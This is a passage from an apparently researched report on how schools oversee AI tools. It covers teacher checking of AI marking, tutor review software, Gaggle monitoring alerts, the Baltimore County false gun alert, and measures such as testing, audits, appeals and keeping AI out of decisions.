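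A serious weakness of this approach is that teachers who have a standard may not apply it well. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, and they still left about half of the AI's error in place. It is safer for the teacher to decide on a mark before she looks at the AI's, but this saves her much less time. Farooq and colleagues propose that software show each AI-written question next to the textbook passage it draws on. That should make checking faster, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps teachers catch more errors.

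A teacher overseeing AI also has to know the subject. A science teacher in the study twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. Since then, the teacher has read the textbook before using AI.

The evidence is also limited to what a small group of teachers said they did or would do. Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though they could have checked the marking against answer keys, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort. The researchers expect the pattern to differ in places where textbooks have less authority. A marking scheme for English essays might ask for "well-chosen evidence", and two good teachers can disagree about whether an essay has it.

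### What better software can do for the person checking

Reviewing AI conversations is tedious, and Faas and colleagues tried to improve it by redesigning the screen for the eight tutors on the university statistics course. Besides the filter for choosing conversations, they added several features in the ninth week:

- *Sharing.* Tutors could post an interesting conversation for the others to discuss. This gave them a sense of community, and they had already been doing it privately.
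- *An inbox.* Tutors received comments on their reviews. They liked this but wanted comments more often.
- *Messages to students.* A tutor could write to a student whom the AI had confused. Some found this more direct than reviewing, although one tutor used it to correct the AI.
- *Saving for later.* Tutors could set a conversation aside. One valued this mainly as a way to discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

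These features are fairly cheap, and schools could ask vendors for them. But the tutors still couldn't tell whether their reviews had any effect, which was their biggest concern. They also had no clear standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor saw a fault in one conversation and the opposite fault in the next. Others gave contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard to make the results fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone responsible for the course has to choose it.

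A school can set such a standard with little effort. Before teachers review a maths chatbot's conversations, the head of maths could write half a page on how much help it may give, when it should reveal an answer, and what teachers should do if it breaks these rules. The school also needs to act on the reviews and tell teachers what it changed, since a screen can show the effect of their reviews only if there was one.

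Faas and colleagues warn against making oversight more rewarding by having overseers learn from the AI, because the more an overseer learns from a system, the less independent her judgment of it becomes. Some of the tutors in the Eedi trial enjoyed learning from LearnLM's answers, and three of the five interviewed afterwards said that supervising it had taught them something about teaching. That is good for their students, but those three tutors may now be less likely to notice when LearnLM's way of explaining something is wrong.

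### Sending alerts to somebody else first

Schools have already moved the first check in safety monitoring away from teachers. About 1,500 American districts use software from the company Gaggle to monitor some six million students. According to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an algorithm scans what students write on school accounts and devices at any hour and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to reviewers at the company. The reviewers alert the school if they think it might be serious, and phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, they may contact the police.

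Software alerts solve the problem of time. No teacher could read everything her students type at night, but a counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, received only three or four alerts a month. The district pays $328,036 for the software over three school years, or about $5 per student a year. Staff there credit it with helping them reach students who might otherwise have struggled without telling anyone.

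Having company staff review alerts first still leaves the reviewer short of information, because they see a screenshot and don't know the student. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and over 200 came from homework. If these alerts went through the company's usual process, a person had looked at them and passed them on. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", though an English teacher would have recognised it as a college essay at once.

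A more serious failure occurred in Tennessee in August 2023. After friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her complexion and called her Mexican, she replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which Gaggle's software flagged. Police arrested her the same morning and, according to her mother, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so even a teacher who knew she was joking might not have been free to handle it within the school. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment".

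Adding people to the process also exposes more of what students write. Gaggle used links without passwords so that staff could open alerts quickly on their phones at night. Vancouver's schools then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about depression, abuse or sexuality. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, but Gaggle alerted school officials to something private in it. According to a classmate, the teacher didn't know the school was testing the software. Durham's school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

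The case for monitoring is that some alerts may save lives. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school could reasonably accept many false alarms to catch such threats. But no independent research shows that this kind of software reduces suicide or violence. An alert also helps only if someone trained can respond to it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, told Bryan and Lurye that without enough counsellors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". Vancouver's monitoring contract costs about as much as employing one more counsellor.

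### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In Lawrence, the reviewers seem to have let false alarms through. Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on a student even though reviewers there had caught the false alarm.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. Trained safety staff are supposed to review each alert and either confirm it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of this timeline:

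| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

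The reviewers did their job within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because the alert had gone to 15 people and the cancellation didn't reach all of them in practice. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused to enlarge the image, and that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

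In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewers had less causal power than they seemed to have. They could cancel the alert in the software but couldn't stop someone else from acting on it. The district regarded the messages to principals as for awareness only, but a principal can hardly be expected to ignore a picture of an apparent gun. The district had no attendance records, so the inspector general couldn't verify that staff had received the training it described.

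The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. Sending alerts only to reviewers until they have confirmed them would probably be the most effective change. The Kenwood review took no more than two minutes, but even that delay would matter if a student did have a gun. However, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 have required the police, so sending unreviewed alerts to principals creates many more chances for a mistake like this one. If the district still wants principals to know at once, a reviewer could phone them when an alert is false.

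The police had a last chance to correct the mistake, but they met the student with guns drawn. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers who doubted the alert during the incident. By then they could only limit the harm, and the student is now in therapy, according to his grandfather.

Clearer messages also can't make the software more accurate. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks later an alert sent police to Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon. The district's three-year contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million.

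### Reducing the number of errors to catch

The other option is to leave less for a person to catch in the first place. Four measures can do this, and each deals with errors that a classroom teacher is badly placed to notice:

| Measure | Errors it catches that a teacher can't | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | Faults that would affect every class from the first day | Staff time before anyone benefits | Very rare faults, and those that later updates introduce |
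| Independent audits of samples | Bias that shows only across many classes | Examiners' time | Individual mistakes outside the sample |
| Student appeals | Errors that depend on facts only the student knows | Time to hear each case | Mistakes in a student's favour, and students who don't appeal |
| Keeping AI out of a decision | Errors that nobody could find or reverse in time | Any benefit the AI would have brought | Mistakes that people make themselves |

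None of these arrangements fully replaces the teacher. A test before purchase can't show that today's hint has confused a particular student. But the arrangements can leave her with fewer errors to catch, and those errors can be ones she is more likely to recognise.

### Testing a tool before buying it

Schools usually can't rely on vendors' claims. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot in England found the evidence for education technology often fragmented and most companies' claims impossible to substantiate. England's product standards and the EU's conformity assessments may rule out some bad products, but they don't show how well an essay-marking tool marks a particular school's essays.

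A school could test an AI marking tool by running it on 100 old essays that its teachers have already marked. If the tool ignores evidence that students put in their own words, the test will show it repeatedly marking such essays too low. A teacher who sees five of these essays a week might put each low mark down to chance. To test a chatbot, a few staff and older students could spend an afternoon trying to make it give away answers.

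Rare but serious errors are much harder to find this way. If a test of *n* messages turns up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Eedi's tutors found nothing harmful in 3,617 drafts, so the true rate of harmful messages could still be as high as about one in 1,200. At that rate, a school with 40 chatbot lessons a week and 300 AI messages in each would have about ten harmful messages among the 12,000 generated every week.

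The true rate is probably far lower, but even a test of this size can't show that, and few schools could run a bigger one. Vendors or national bodies would have to test for rare harms with hundreds of thousands of messages, including some from students who are upset or deliberately provoking the AI. Schools would still need a way to respond when a harmful reply reaches a student.

### Auditing a sample

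An audit uses the same method after the school has bought the tool, and its main advantage over a teacher is the number of cases. Take the essay marker that gives second-language writers two points too few. Suppose its marks also differ from a careful examiner's by about three points on a typical essay, sometimes up and sometimes down. The standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce between two groups of students, is

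3 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of essays in each group. A teacher with four second-language writers and 26 other students gets a standard error of 1.6 points. Even if she re-marks all 30 essays perfectly, she can't tell whether a two-point gap is bias or bad luck. A district that takes 50 essays from each group gets a standard error of 0.6 points, so a gap of two points is very unlikely to be chance.

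At five minutes an essay, re-marking those 100 essays takes a little over eight hours, which is not much time for a district with hundreds of teachers. The examiners shouldn't see the AI's marks first, or their own marks may end up too close to the AI's. The district can reuse the examiners' marks whenever the vendor updates the tool. Staff can run the same essays through it again and see whether the results have changed, as long as the vendor hasn't used those essays to improve its product.

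Somebody independent should choose the sample and publish the result, because the vendor and the official who chose the product both have a reason not to look hard for errors. Outside researchers showed that Wisconsin's dropout scores were too pessimistic. Lurye reports that companies closely guard the rate of false alerts from monitoring software, so the public learns it only if schools track it themselves. Recording whether each alert was real takes seconds. Officials in Lawrence had done so, which let journalists later work out that most of the alerts were false.

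An audit finds patterns but doesn't correct anyone's mark. If it shows that the marker treats second-language writers unfairly, the district still has to re-mark their essays.

### Letting students correct the record

Students sometimes have evidence that no teacher or auditor has. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so staff couldn't easily check them. Students who had kept copies on their own devices showed that the alert was false. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

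An appeal in this case depended on the students knowing about the accusation and on some of them happening to have copies of the flagged material. A school could make appeals much more reliable by telling students promptly what the software has flagged and by requiring the software to keep that material securely until someone has settled the case.

Appeals also catch errors in only one direction, because few students will complain that an AI marker gave them too many points, even though an inflated mark can hide that a student needs help. Confident students with determined parents are probably more likely to appeal, so a school that relies on appeals alone may correct the marks of the students who need it least. This is another reason to audit a random sample of marks as well.

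Some complaints are about whether a system should exist, and re-marking work, apologising or making the algorithm more accurate can't settle those. For example, students and former students in Lawrence sued the school district over Gaggle. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* reports that their suit alleges the district searches all students' expression "without any suspicion" that they have done anything wrong.

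### Keeping AI out of some decisions

A school can also decide not to use AI where a mistake would be serious and nobody could find and reverse it in time. It could rule out automatic calls to the police, for example, because officers may handcuff a student before anyone has looked at the context. It could still allow AI comments on a practice essay, because the student and teacher can both check them against the essay and nothing permanent depends on them.

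Sometimes a school needs to exclude AI from only one step. Baltimore County could keep its cameras but let only a reviewer who has confirmed an alert call the police. Schools in Tennessee can't exempt themselves from the state's reporting law, but legislators could let a trained adult determine whether a message is a threat before the school reports it.

The drawback of excluding AI is that people make mistakes too. Boston's old bus schedule favoured better-off students, and the algorithm the city rejected would have been fairer. A counsellor who decides without a risk score may overlook a quiet student whose grades have been slipping. A school that is considering excluding AI should compare its error rate with that of the people who would otherwise decide. It should also consider whether those people would explain their decision and change it when they are wrong.

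Bans are hard to enforce when the tool is on a teacher's own phone. In the Punjab study, a vice-principal prohibited teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook, but they kept using it informally, and administrators used it for their own work. A teacher breaking the rules is less likely to ask a colleague to check what the chatbot wrote. Bans work better for systems the school buys and runs, such as dropout scores and camera alerts, because the school can turn them off.
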